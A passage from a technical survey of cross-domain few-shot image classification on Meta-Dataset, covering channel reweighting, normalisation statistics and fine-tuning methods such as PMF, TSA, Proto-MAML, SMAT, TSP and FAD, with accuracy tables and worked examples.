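| MSCOCO | 44.4 | 53.5 | 52.8 | 59.9 |

The shuffling fault probably did not affect the Traffic Signs scores. The prototypical network scored 47.5%, close to the 47.1% that Triantafillou and colleagues obtained with the benchmark's own code.

Most of the improvement came from comparing parts, which alone added 28 points on Aircraft and 23 on Traffic Signs. The self-supervised tasks then added another 2.4 and 4.5. Comparing parts also added 10 points on ImageNet's own test classes, so averaging over the whole image hurts accuracy even without a large domain shift. Accuracy rose least on Textures, as expected, since its images have few distinct parts to match.

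The backbone's weights stay fixed at test time in every column, so a frozen network can do far better on unfamiliar domains than it does in the prototypical baseline. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the comparison method, because Doersch and colleagues trained each backbone together with its own method. The CrossTransformer's backbone may therefore have learned better features.

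### Channel importance

A *channel* is one entry of the feature vector. Luo, Xu and Xu (2022), in *Channel Importance Matters in Few-Shot Image Classification*, argue that a backbone keeps emphasising the channels that mattered for its training classes, even when a new task depends on others. They tested this by rescaling the features at test time without touching the backbone. Each channel value $\lambda$ above zero becomes

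$$\phi(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\left[\ln\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}+1\right)\right]^{1.3}}$$

and zero stays zero. The formula raises small values much more than large ones. A value of 0.01 becomes 0.137 and a value of 0.2 becomes 0.469, so a 20-fold difference shrinks to about 3.4-fold. Channels that the backbone had almost silenced now have some influence on the distance.

Luo, Xu and Xu applied the same formula to 11 trained networks and 19 test datasets, using 5-way 5-shot tasks. Average accuracy rose on every dataset, by 7.5 points on Omniglot, 6.3 on Quick Draw and 3.3 on Traffic Signs, but only 0.7 on MSCOCO. Accuracy on MSCOCO fell by about half a point for the two networks that had ordinary 50-layer backbones and were trained on ImageNet with class labels.

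When a network was trained on each of ten datasets and tested on all ten, the formula helped only when the test dataset was different from the training dataset. This is good evidence that the weighting is wrong because of the shift, not because of a general flaw in the features. The improvement also shows that the backbones had kept some useful information, because the formula only rescales each channel separately and can't add any.

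The formula is a crude correction, since it treats every task alike. For a task with two classes, Luo, Xu and Xu derive a better weight for each channel:

$$\text{weight} \propto \frac{|m_1-m_2|}{s_1+s_2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the channel's averages in the two classes, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ measure how much it varies within each. A channel should get a large weight if it differs a lot between the classes and little within them. The table gives accuracy on two-way, five-shot tasks for a prototypical network trained on mini-ImageNet. Random guessing would score 50%.

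| Test images | Original features | Simple formula | Ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet test classes | 90.5 | 91.3 | 93.1 |
| Traffic Signs | 85.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| Quick Draw | 82.4 | 85.1 | 89.4 |
| Fungi | 74.6 | 77.2 | 88.4 |
| Skin lesions | 65.7 | 68.6 | 69.1 |

The ideal weights are useful only for diagnosis because they require labels for the whole test dataset. Some of the gain comes from that extra information, which would help even without a domain shift. But the gain was only 2.6 points on mini-ImageNet, compared with 7.3 on Traffic Signs and 13.8 on Fungi. For Traffic Signs and Fungi, much of the necessary information was therefore present in the features but weighted wrongly. The problem seems different for skin lesions, where accuracy stayed below 70% even with ideal weights. The features may lack the necessary information, or rescaling each channel may not be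 enough to extract it.

In *From Channel Bias to Feature Redundancy*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) removed channels altogether. On 5-way 1-shot Aircraft tasks, a linear classifier did best with about 110 of a backbone's 2,048 channels. No single selection would work for every task, because over 85% of the channels ranked among the ten most useful for at least one pair of aircraft classes. This experiment also used statistics from the test dataset.

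They also built a version that needs only the support set. It makes altered copies of the support images, estimates each channel's importance from them and rescales the features accordingly. With DINOv2, a large self-supervised network, five-shot accuracy with a linear classifier rose from 73.2% to 76.3% on Traffic Signs. It did not change on Birds, where it was already 98.8%. With CLIP, accuracy on Traffic Signs rose from 78.6% to 84.8%. So wrong weighting also affects models like DINOv2 and CLIP, not just small backbones trained on ImageNet.

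Fine-tuning seems to make a similar correction by itself. When Luo, Xu and Xu fine-tuned a backbone on the support set, their formula no longer improved its accuracy. But they ran this test only on mini-ImageNet, where the shift is small.

### When the distance rule misreads the features

Wrong weighting and a misleading distance rule are hard to tell apart, because the nearest-centroid rule gives more weight to features with larger values. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two classes and two features. The first feature averages −1 in one class and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The second averages −10 and 10, with a standard deviation of 10. The second feature has more influence on the distance because its values are larger, even though it separates the classes less reliably.

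| Head | Support images per class | First feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid or linear classifier | 1 | 90.8% | 75.9% |
| Nearest centroid | 500 | 95.2% | 84.4% |
| Linear classifier | 500 | 95.2% | 97.4% |

With 500 images per class, the second feature helps the linear classifier, so the feature contains useful information. But including it makes the nearest-centroid rule 11 points worse. The centroids are 20 apart on the second feature and 2 apart on the first, so the rule gives the second feature ten times the weight, however noisy it is. More support images improve the centroids but don't change this weighting.

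A linear classifier can learn to discount the noisy feature only if it has enough examples to estimate the noise. With one image per class, it draws the same boundary as the nearest-centroid rule. On real features, Zhang and colleagues found that extra channels stopped harming a linear classifier after a few dozen images per class, but still harmed the nearest-centroid rule with hundreds.

Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, give a general measure of the problem. They prove limits on the error of frozen features that depend mainly on

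$$\tilde V_{ij} = \frac{u^{\top}\Sigma_i\, u}{\lVert \mu_i-\mu_j\rVert^2}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the class averages, $u$ is the direction from one to the other, and $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance of class $i$. The numerator is the variance of class $i$ along $u$, because variation in other directions doesn't affect the comparison between the two classes. Lower values are better. In the example above, the measure is 0.09 with the first feature alone and 0.25 with both. The theory explains when a frozen backbone will work, but it can't predict which unfamiliar domains will have a high value.

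The centroids can also be wrong, especially when each comes from a single image. *Training-Free Spectral Transductive Refinement for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* (2026) uses the unlabelled query images to improve each class's centroid while the backbone stays frozen. The gain was largest with one labelled image per class. With five, it averaged only 0.70 points on unfamiliar domains. Poorly estimated centroids are therefore unlikely to explain much of the loss on Meta-Dataset, where classes often have 15 or 20 support images.

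A related experiment suggests that a more elaborate head can also fail to use features correctly. *Align or Fail* (2026) studied panoptic segmentation, in which a system labels every pixel of an image, and replaced the backbone while keeping the same recognition method. With DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2, results improved on the training domain and similar images but fell sharply on street and railway scenes. Results on street scenes did not fall in the same way with DINOv2. The existing recognition method may therefore fail to use new features well on unfamiliar images, even if they work better on familiar ones. Segmentation differs from few-shot classification, so this evidence is only indirect.

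### Batch-normalisation statistics

Domain shift can also distort the features inside the backbone, before any head sees them. Many convolutional networks use *batch normalisation*, which adjusts each channel so that its values have a standard average and spread:

$$a' = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ come from the current batch of images. The network also keeps running averages of them, which it normally uses at test time.

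These stored values can be badly wrong for unfamiliar images. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training photographs, but a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on line drawings. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, normalizing with the stored values gives the drawings a mean of 3 instead of 0. Many networks then replace negative values with zero, which would remove about half of the channel's values on photographs but almost none on drawings. The later layers therefore receive a pattern that didn't occur in training.

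Bronskill, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *TaskNorm*, compared several ways to choose the mean and variance. The simplest alternative takes them from the support set of each task. TaskNorm, their own method, mixes these with statistics from the individual image $x$. For the mean, the mixture is

$$\mu = \alpha\,\mu_{\text{support}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mu_x$$

The network learns how $\alpha$ should depend on the size of the support set. With more than about 25 support images, $\alpha$ is usually close to 1, so the support set provides nearly everything. Neither method uses the other query images, so neither has the unfair advantage described earlier.

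These are results for prototypical networks after multi-domain training:

| Dataset | Status | Stored statistics | Support-set statistics | TaskNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | In-domain | 43.6 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Omniglot | In-domain | 77.5 | 90.4 | 90.6 |
| Quick Draw | In-domain | 62.1 | 74.2 | 77.5 |
| Traffic Signs | Out-of-domain | 59.5 | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| MSCOCO | Out-of-domain | 36.6 | 38.6 | 38.5 |
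| CIFAR-10 | Out-of-domain | 57.3 | 63.0 | 67.6 |

Replacing the stored statistics with those of the support set raised accuracy by an average of 5.2 points on the eight in-domain datasets and 4.5 points on the five out-of-domain ones, so the benefit is not specific to unfamiliar datasets. The same stored statistics are used for photographs, drawings and handwriting, so they can fit a dataset poorly even if the model was trained on it.

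The pattern was different for CNAPs, a method that uses a second network to adjust the backbone for each task. Its original version kept the statistics from the backbone's pre-training. The version with TaskNorm scored 2.2 points higher on average in-domain and 5.6 points higher out-of-domain. The original version's scores come from an earlier paper, so other differences in training may have contributed to the gap.

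The normalisation method can also change the results of other experiments. The self-supervised tasks of Doersch and colleagues gave reliable gains when the prototypical network used normalisation statistics from the support set. With stored averages instead, the same tasks lowered accuracy on Birds from 71.7% to 60.9%.

Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, mostly use layer normalisation. It calculates its statistics separately for each image, so it does not rely on stored averages that may not fit a new domain. But *Random Registers for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports that transformers' attention maps, which indicate how strongly the network weights each part of an image, failed to pick out the objects in unfamiliar domains. Training extra input vectors on the original domain made transfer worse, while replacing those vectors with random noise improved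 it. The attention maps alone would only be correlational evidence, but the effect of replacing the vectors suggests that the network had adapted too closely to its original domain.

### Wider training helps mainly the domains it covers

If a backbone lacks features for drawings or road signs, an obvious remedy is to train it on more kinds of images. Meta-Dataset's two training conditions test this. The table shows the earlier prototypical-network results for Omniglot and Quick Draw alongside those for the two reserved datasets, and adds the average change across all seven methods that Triantafillou and colleagues compared.

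| Dataset | In multi-domain training? | ImageNet-only | Multi-domain | Change | Average change, seven methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | Yes | 59.98 | 79.56 | +19.58 | +26.0 |
| Quick Draw | Yes | 48.96 | 64.88 | +15.92 | +14.4 |
| Traffic Signs | No | 47.12 | 46.48 | −0.64 | +0.3 |
| MSCOCO | No | 41.00 | 39.87 | −1.13 | −2.5 |

Every method improved on Omniglot and Quick Draw. On Traffic Signs, the changes ranged from a loss of 8.0 points to a gain of 7.8 and averaged close to zero. On MSCOCO, six of the seven methods got worse.

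Because the test tasks stayed the same, this experiment tests the effect of the training data directly instead of relying on a correlation between datasets. Training on drawings and handwriting produces better features for new drawings and characters, but the experiment can't show whether the backbone gained new information or learned to give existing information more weight. Less training on ImageNet probably explains some of the loss on MSCOCO's photographs.

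Training data can cover a domain without including the test dataset. Training on Omniglot's characters probably helped with MNIST's digits, as the earlier comparison suggested, and much larger training sets can cover many more kinds of images. But none of the eight training datasets closely resembles Traffic Signs, and adding 2,432 training classes did not make the prototypical network better at recognising traffic signs.

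## How does fine-tuning on a handful of labelled images work?

When the training data contains nothing like road signs, the best information about a new road-sign task comes from its own support set. Fine-tuning methods differ in which weights they change, where those weights start and how they measure the error. Changing more weights allows larger corrections but increases the risk of overfitting.

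### Full fine-tuning with PMF

Hu and colleagues fine-tune every weight in the backbone. Later papers call the method PMF, for pre-training, meta-training and fine-tuning. The default backbone is a small vision transformer, pre-trained on ImageNet with DINO and then meta-trained on up to 200,000 simulated tasks with the nearest-centroid rule.

Fine-tuning needs labelled images, and only the support images have labels. Computing the class centroids from these images and then classifying the same images is a weak test, because each image helped determine the centroid of its own class. With one image per class, the image and the centroid are identical, so they match perfectly whatever the backbone does. Training can then only push the classes apart, and can't make the backbone produce similar features for a stop sign in sun and in shade.

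PMF avoids this by using altered copies of the support images as pseudo-queries. In the road-sign task with 25 support photographs, each step runs as follows:

1. Pass the 25 original photographs through the backbone and average the features of each class to get five centroids.
2. Make a randomly altered copy of each photograph.
3. Pass the copies through the same backbone and measure the cosine similarity between each copy's features and each centroid. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.
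4. Turn the similarities into class probabilities and compute the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the correct class gets a low probability.
5. Adjust all the backbone's weights to reduce the loss, using a common variant of gradient descent called Adam.

Write $\tilde x_i$ for the altered copy of image $x_i$, $y_i$ for its class and $n$ for the number of support images. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(\tilde x_i),\,c_{y_i})\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(f(\tilde x_i),\,c_k)\big)}$$

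PMF's head has no weights of its own, so fine-tuning changes only the backbone. Each update moves both the centroids and the copies' features, because the backbone computes both. After 50 steps, PMF recomputes the centroids with the new weights and classifies the real query images.

Hu and colleagues apply the alterations with a probability of 0.9. In their experiments, higher probabilities worked better and 50 steps gave good results, but the learning rate mattered most. They chose these settings using tasks from the two reserved datasets, Traffic Signs and MSCOCO, so PMF's results on those datasets benefited somewhat from tuning.

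PMF chooses a learning rate for each dataset from a set of options that includes zero. On six of the eight in-domain datasets, its published accuracy is the same to two decimal places with and without fine-tuning, presumably because the search chose zero. If so, the "fine-tuned" scores on those six datasets are frozen-transfer scores.

The choice of head affects accuracy even when a method trains the whole backbone. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same 18-layer residual network, already trained on multiple domains, with either a nearest-centroid rule or a new linear output layer. The nearest-centroid rule did better on all 13 datasets. Its average accuracy was 77.0% on the eight in-domain datasets and 76.6% on the five out-of-domain ones, compared with 71.6% and 65.6% for the linear layer.

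### Proto-MAML and a better starting point for the head

A new output layer starts without any information about the classes. Proto-MAML, introduced by Triantafillou and colleagues, instead starts it from the class centroids.

The method builds on MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which learns starting weights that a few gradient steps can adapt to a new task. Each round of meta-training fine-tunes the network on a support set, measures its error on the query set and adjusts the starting weights to reduce that error. The number of classes varies between tasks in Meta-Dataset, so MAML can't learn one fixed output layer for all of them. Triantafillou and colleagues instead start each task with an output layer set to zero.

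Starting from zero wastes the first step for the backbone. For an output layer with weights $W_k$ for class $k$, the gradient that reaches the features of an image is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x)} = \sum_k (p_k - t_k)\,W_k$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If every $W_k$ is zero, so is the gradient, and the first step changes only the output layer.

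Proto-MAML uses the fact that the nearest-centroid rule is already linear, with a score of $2c_k\cdot f(x) - \lVert c_k\rVert^2$ for each class. An output layer computes exactly this score if its weights and biases start at

$$W_k = 2c_k, \qquad b_k = -\lVert c_k\rVert^2$$

For example, the stop-sign centroid (4, 1) gives weights of (8, 2) and a bias of −17. Before any fine-tuning, this layer makes the same predictions as the nearest-centroid rule.

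It also gives the backbone a useful gradient from the first step. One of the five stop-sign photographs in the earlier example had features (3, 2), which are closer to the "no entry" centroid at (3, 3) than to the "stop" centroid. The rule therefore gives "no entry" a probability of 72% and "stop" 27%. Substituting the centroids into the gradient formula and reversing the sign gives a push of about (1.5, −2.9) on these features, away from the "no entry" centroid and towards the region where the other stop signs lie. Every support photograph produces a push like this, and the backbone's weights have to accommodate them all.

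Fine-tuning then updates the output layer and the backbone together. PMF recomputes its centroids at every step, but Proto-MAML uses them only to set the starting weights and biases, which can then change independently. For example, if training raised the "no entry" bias from −18 to −16, the query at (4, 2) would switch from "stop" to "no entry" even if its features stayed the same.

Exact MAML tracks how each fine-tuning step depends on the starting weights, which requires second derivatives. Triantafillou and colleagues tried this and often ran out of memory, so they used a first-order approximation that ignores those derivatives. They still let gradients flow through the centroids used to initialise the output layer. With this initialisation, Proto-MAML beat first-order MAML by a large margin on Meta-Dataset.

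### Task-specific adapters

Li and colleagues keep the backbone's original weights and train small adapters beside them. Later papers call this method TSA, for task-specific adapters. The main version uses an 18-layer residual network distilled from eight networks, one trained on each training dataset.

Most layers of this network are convolutions, which slide small grids of weights, usually 3×3, over their input. Write $h$ for the input to layer $l$ and $f_l(h)$ for the layer's original output. TSA adds a second path:

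$$f'_l(h) = f_l(h) + h * \alpha_l$$

Here $\alpha_l$ is the adapter and $*$ means convolution. In the main version, the adapter is a 1×1 convolution. At each position in the image, it computes weighted sums of all the channel values, without using neighbouring positions.

Adding the outputs of two convolutions gives the same result as adding their weights. When TSA puts a 1×1 adapter beside a 3×3 layer, it therefore changes only the middle weight of each 3×3 kernel, or one weight in nine. TSA is in effect full fine-tuning with most of the weights held fixed, and its adapters contain 10.93% as many weights as the backbone.

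Each adapter starts as an identity matrix multiplied by 0.0001, so the network initially produces almost exactly its frozen features. Random starting values worked about as well. After the last layer, TSA applies a trainable linear map to the whole feature vector:

$$z = A f(x)$$

The matrix $A$ starts as the identity, and the nearest-centroid rule classifies $z$. TSA trains the adapters and $A$ together for 40 steps with the Adadelta optimiser, minimising the cross-entropy loss on the support images. Unlike PMF, it classifies the same images it used to compute the centroids.

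Li and colleagues chose this design after testing several alternatives. One replaces the 1×1 convolution with a single scaling factor per channel, which needs 512 weights instead of 262,144 in a layer with 512 channels. Another places the adapter after the frozen layer instead of beside it. This *serial* adapter receives only the frozen layer's output, whereas a *residual* adapter receives the layer's original input.

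The table gives averages over the eight in-domain and five out-of-domain datasets, calculated from their results. All rows use the same backbone and the nearest-centroid rule.

| What trains on the support set | Trained weights, relative to backbone | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 79.2 | 64.9 |
| Whole backbone | 100% | 77.0 | 76.6 |
| Serial channel scaling | 0.06% | 79.4 | 73.2 |
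| Residual channel scaling | 1.57% | 79.6 | 75.4 |
| Serial 1×1 convolution | 12.50% | 79.6 | 72.8 |
| Residual 1×1 convolution | 10.93% | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| Final linear map only | 2.34% | 80.4 | 70.6 |
| Residual scaling and final map | 3.91% | 80.3 | 77.3 |
| Residual 1×1 convolution and final map (TSA) | 13.27% | 80.4 | 78.1 |

The adapter's position mattered more than its size. On out-of-domain datasets, residual adapters beat serial ones by 2.2 points with channel scaling and by 3.8 points with 1×1 convolutions. Li and colleagues suggest that serial adapters can damage what the backbone has learned because everything has to pass through them.

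The smallest adapters did surprisingly well. Serial scaling trained fewer than one weight for every thousand in the backbone, yet it achieved about 70% of the out-of-domain gain from training the whole network. This fits the earlier evidence that backbones often contain useful channels but scale them wrongly. The result isn't direct proof, because rescaling the early layers also changes what the later layers compute.

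Full fine-tuning and residual 1×1 adapters performed almost equally well out-of-domain. In-domain, full fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, but the adapters did not. Holding most weights fixed probably protected useful features, though TSA's lower learning rate on the in-domain datasets may explain part of the protection.

On its own, the final linear map matched the complete method in-domain, but its out-of-domain average was 7.5 points lower. This suggests that a better combination of the final features is enough for familiar kinds of images, but that unfamiliar ones also need changes deeper in the network.

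In another experiment that supports this, Li and colleagues added adapters to more and more of the network's four blocks of layers, keeping the final map each time.

| Blocks with adapters | In-domain average | Traffic Signs | Out-of-domain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last block | 80.6 | 70.6 | 73.3 |
| Last two | 80.7 | 77.2 | 75.8 |
| Last three | 80.7 | 81.5 | 77.6 |
| All four | 80.4 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

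In-domain accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on Traffic Signs rose by 12 points. If the early layers discard details that distinguish road signs, adapters near the end of the network can't recover them.

More fine-tuning steps also helped mainly on out-of-domain datasets, where average accuracy rose from 74.9% after 10 steps to 77.4% after 20, 78.1% after 40, and only 78.2% after 60. Accuracy on Fungi, an in-domain dataset, fell from 68.4% after 10 steps to 66.2% after 60.

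The adapters can be smaller without much loss. A large matrix $\alpha$ can be replaced by the product of two thin ones:

$$\alpha = V\gamma^{\top}$$

If the original matrix is 512 by 512, each thin matrix might be 512 by 16. Together, the two thin matrices contain 16,384 weights, a sixteenth as many as the original. Using such products in the last two blocks reduced the trained weights from about 13% to 4% of the backbone's size, with similar accuracy.

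### Counterparts for vision transformers

TSA places its adapters beside convolutions, but vision transformers consist mainly of attention and fully connected layers. An attention layer compares each patch of the image with the other patches and gives it information from those that match best.

*eTT*, or efficient Transformer Tuning (2022), inserts a few trainable vectors into each attention layer, and every patch can attend to them as if they were additional patches. eTT initializes these vectors from the features of each class's support images, so they carry information about the task before training begins. It also trains small offsets that shift the output of each layer, while the transformer's original weights stay fixed.

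*LN-Tune* (2023) trains only the network's existing layer-normalisation parameters. Like batch normalisation, layer normalisation applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to every channel. LN-Tune updates both on the support set, so it is closely related to channel scaling. A small vision transformer has 25 of these layers with 384 channels each, which gives 19,200 trainable numbers, or about 0.09% of its 21 million weights.

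*LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), a more general method that came from work on language models, adds the product of two thin matrices to a fixed weight matrix, much like the compressed version of TSA. *Unleashing the Power of Meta-tuning for Few-shot Generalization Through Sparse Interpolated Experts* (Chen, Tack and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, starting from PMF's meta-trained transformer. LoRA averaged 85.6% in-domain and 72.9% out-of-domain, against 85.0% and 72.7% for full fine-tuning. Training fewer weights therefore did not lower average accuracy with this backbone.

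### FLUTE: predict the starting values, then tune them

A second network could predict an adapter's starting values from the support set, instead of leaving them at a neutral setting, and perhaps avoid gradient descent on that set. Li and colleagues tried this with residual channel scaling and got an out-of-domain average of 64.5%, slightly below the frozen backbone's 64.9%. Training the same kind of adapter directly on the support set gave 75.4%.

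FLUTE (2021) combines prediction with training. Its adapters scale and shift each channel, a design known as FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation). The method has three stages:

1. Train one shared backbone on all the training datasets, with a separate set of scales and shifts for each dataset.
2. Train a small network to recognise which dataset a support set comes from. On a new task, use its probabilities to blend the stored scales and shifts.
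3. Fine-tune the blended values on the support set by gradient descent.

Suppose the small network gives a new road-sign task a probability of 70% for ImageNet and 30% for Quick Draw. If a channel's scale is 1.2 for ImageNet and 0.4 for Quick Draw, its scale for the new task starts at 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.96. Gradient descent then adjusts this scale using the labelled road signs.

The stored values limit the quality of the blend. After ImageNet-only training, FLUTE has only one set of values, so it has nothing to blend. Its average on the nine original out-of-domain datasets was 53.2%, below the 56.7% of a prototypical network without fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also think the likely reason is the lack of other training domains.

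### Refinements since 2024

Later methods improve on PMF and TSA. SMAT changes the starting weights, TSP changes the direction of each gradient step, and FAD changes the structure of the adapters. The table compares each with its own baseline after multi-domain training.

| Method | Baseline | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAT | PMF, all weights fine-tuned | 85.0 → 85.8 | 72.7 → 75.3 | 10 |
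| TSP | TSA | 80.4 → 81.6 | 78.1 → 79.8 | 5 |
| FAD | TSA | 80.2 → 80.9 | 77.2 → 79.1 | 5 |

Only the gains can be compared between rows, and only roughly. SMAT uses a transformer and different test datasets. TSP and FAD both build on TSA but use results from different versions of the evaluation code.

**SMAT.** Chen and colleagues argue that PMF's meta-training harms general features, because every training task changes the same weights. SMAT (Sparse MetA-Tuning) keeps the pre-trained weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and learns one set of possible changes, $\delta$. It also learns several masks $z_m$ made of zeros and ones. Each mask selects part of $\delta$, and the resulting selection is called an expert. For a new task, the starting weights are

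$$\theta = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \sum_m a_m\,(z_m \odot \delta)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. A small network chooses the mixing weights $a_m$ after reading the class centroids of the support set. Suppose a pre-trained weight is 0.50 and its possible change is 0.20. If the only expert that includes this change has a mixing weight of 0.7, the task starts with 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.64. If no expert includes it, the weight stays at 0.50.

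Fine-tuning then proceeds as in PMF, with 50 Adam steps on the support set. SMAT's gain over PMF was largest out-of-domain, but much of it came from recovering accuracy that PMF's meta-training had lost. Fine-tuning the DINO transformer without any meta-training averaged 74.2% out-of-domain, compared with 72.7% for PMF and 75.3% for SMAT. Meta-training was clearly useful in-domain, where fine-tuning without it reached only 77.8%.

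When Chen and colleagues made the masks sparser, so that more weights kept their pre-trained values, out-of-domain accuracy generally rose and in-domain accuracy fell. Before any fine-tuning, experts placed by hand in the transformer's fully connected layers were about as accurate in-domain as the learned masks, but 1.1 points less accurate out-of-domain.

**TSP.** Ordinary gradient descent applies the same rule to every task. Kang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Specific Preconditioner for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, multiply the gradient by a matrix $P$ that depends on the task:

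$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,P\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ contains the adapter weights and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The matrix $P$, called a *preconditioner*, makes the update larger in some directions than in others. For example, if $P$ has 5 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, it turns a gradient of (0.1, 0.1) into (0.5, 0.1).

TSP learns one preconditioner for each training dataset. During meta-training, it fine-tunes on a support set with that dataset's matrix, then adjusts the matrix to reduce the error on the query set. For a new task, it blends the matrices using the probabilities from a dataset classifier like FLUTE's:

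$$P = \sum_k p_k P_k, \qquad P_k = M_k^{\top}M_k + I$$

FLUTE blends starting values, whereas TSP blends rules for changing them. The form of $P_k$ ensures that the blend is *positive definite*, meaning that $g^{\top}Pg$ is positive for every nonzero gradient $g$. A small enough step therefore always reduces the support loss.

When Kang and colleagues removed the constraint that guarantees a positive definite preconditioner, 29% of the learned matrices stopped being positive definite, and out-of-domain accuracy fell from 79.8% to 73.8%. That is 4.3 points below plain TSA, which uses no preconditioner.

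**FAD.** Shi, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *FAD*, split the input to each adapter into low, middle and high frequencies. Low frequencies describe broad shapes, while high frequencies describe edges and fine texture. A Fourier transform separates the three bands, and each gets its own convolution. The adapter then adds the results to the frozen layer's output:

$$f'_l(h) = f_l(h) + \mathrm{Conv}_{\text{low}}(h_{\text{low}}) + \mathrm{Conv}_{\text{mid}}(h_{\text{mid}}) + \mathrm{Conv}_{\text{high}}(h_{\text{high}})$$

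The convolutions are larger than TSA's, at 3×3 for the low and middle bands and 5×5 for the high band. In a test with five images per class, replacing all three with 1×1 convolutions reduced the out-of-domain average from 73.8% to 68.1%. Using 3×3 convolutions for every band gave 73.4%, so most of the difference came from including neighbouring positions. The frequency split also seems to help, because a version with several convolutions but no split scored between simple adapters and the full method.

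FAD's gain over TSA may come partly from its stopping rule rather than its adapters. TSA always trains for 40 steps, while FAD trains until it classifies 99% of the support images correctly. This rule comes from ProLAD, an earlier adapter method with no frequency split, which had already reached 78.6% out-of-domain, only 0.5 points below FAD. Shi and colleagues also tested different frequency boundaries on the five out-of-domain datasets themselves, which could make FAD's result look slightly better than it would on new data.

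Traffic Signs accounts for roughly two-thirds of the out-of-domain gain of both TSP and FAD. TSP raised accuracy there from 82.8% to 88.5%, and FAD raised it from 83.5% to 89.4%. On the other four datasets, TSP gained an average of 0.7 points and FAD 0.9. Li and colleagues had reached 86.1% on Traffic Signs by fully fine-tuning the same type of backbone and using the nearest-centroid rule. So on road signs, the refinements mostly recover accuracy that TSA lost by holding most of the weights fixed.

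## How much accuracy does fine-tuning recover, and on which datasets?

Fine-tuning recovers a lot of accuracy on a few datasets and little on the rest. When the network is trained only on ImageNet, fine-tuning raises average accuracy on Meta-Dataset's nine unfamiliar datasets by about 10 points. Accuracy rises by over 30 points on road signs in the better-controlled experiments, but by at most 3 on mushrooms. On datasets the network trained on, average accuracy usually changes by two points or less.

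### Two baselines from 2019

Triantafillou and colleagues tested two simple baselines that start from ordinary supervised training. The k-NN baseline freezes the backbone and gives each query image the class of its nearest support image. The Finetune baseline trains a new output layer and, optionally, the backbone.

| Dataset | k-NN, ImageNet-only | Finetune, ImageNet-only | Difference | Difference after multi-domain training |
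|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 41.03 | 45.78 | +4.8 | +4.5 |
| Omniglot | 37.07 | 60.85 | +23.8 | −3.5 |
| Aircraft | 46.81 | 68.69 | +21.9 | +7.1 |
| Birds | 50.13 | 57.31 | +7.2 | −6.5 |
| Textures | 66.36 | 69.05 | +2.7 | +5.6 |
| Quick Draw | 32.06 | 42.60 | +10.5 | +2.2 |
| Fungi | 36.16 | 38.20 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| VGG Flower | 83.10 | 85.51 | +2.4 | +1.8 |
| Traffic Signs | 44.59 | 66.79 | +22.2 | +26.6 |
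| MSCOCO | 30.38 | 34.86 | +4.5 | +5.6 |

The last two columns use the same test tasks, so they show the effect of including a dataset's other classes in training. Finetune's lead on Omniglot disappeared once the training data included other alphabets, and its lead on Aircraft shrank by two-thirds. Its lead stayed above 20 points on Traffic Signs, which contributed no training classes in either condition.

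These differences don't come from fine-tuning alone. The two baselines use different heads, and Triantafillou and colleagues chose each baseline's architecture and image resolution by its accuracy on ImageNet's validation classes. They also used that accuracy to decide whether Finetune should update its backbone.

k-NN is also a weak baseline. The prototypical network, which like k-NN is frozen at test time, scored 59.98% on Omniglot after training only on ImageNet, within a point of Finetune. Finetune beat the prototypical network by more than three points only on Aircraft (by 15.6) and Traffic Signs (by 19.7), and was 11.5 points worse on Birds.

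### One network, frozen and fine-tuned

PMF, by Hu and colleagues, gives a cleaner comparison. They took one meta-trained vision transformer and classified images by nearest centroid, either directly or after fine-tuning the whole backbone on each support set. They chose the learning rate for each dataset using five extra labelled tasks from that dataset.

| Training | Datasets in the average | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Gain |
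|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-only | All ten | 68.38 | 77.53 | +9.2 |
| ImageNet-only | Nine out-of-domain | 67.68 | 77.85 | +10.2 |
| Multi-domain | All ten | 78.43 | 83.13 | +4.7 |
| Multi-domain | Eight in-domain | 84.1 | 85.0 | +0.9 |
| Multi-domain | Two out-of-domain | 55.71 | 75.72 | +20.0 |

The in-domain averages can be calculated from the other rows. With frozen features, the ten datasets average 78.43, for a total of 784.3 points. The two out-of-domain datasets account for 111.4 of those points, which leaves 672.9 for the eight in-domain datasets, an average of 84.1. The same calculation gives 85.0 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning added 47 points in total across the ten datasets, 40 of them on Traffic Signs and MSCOCO.

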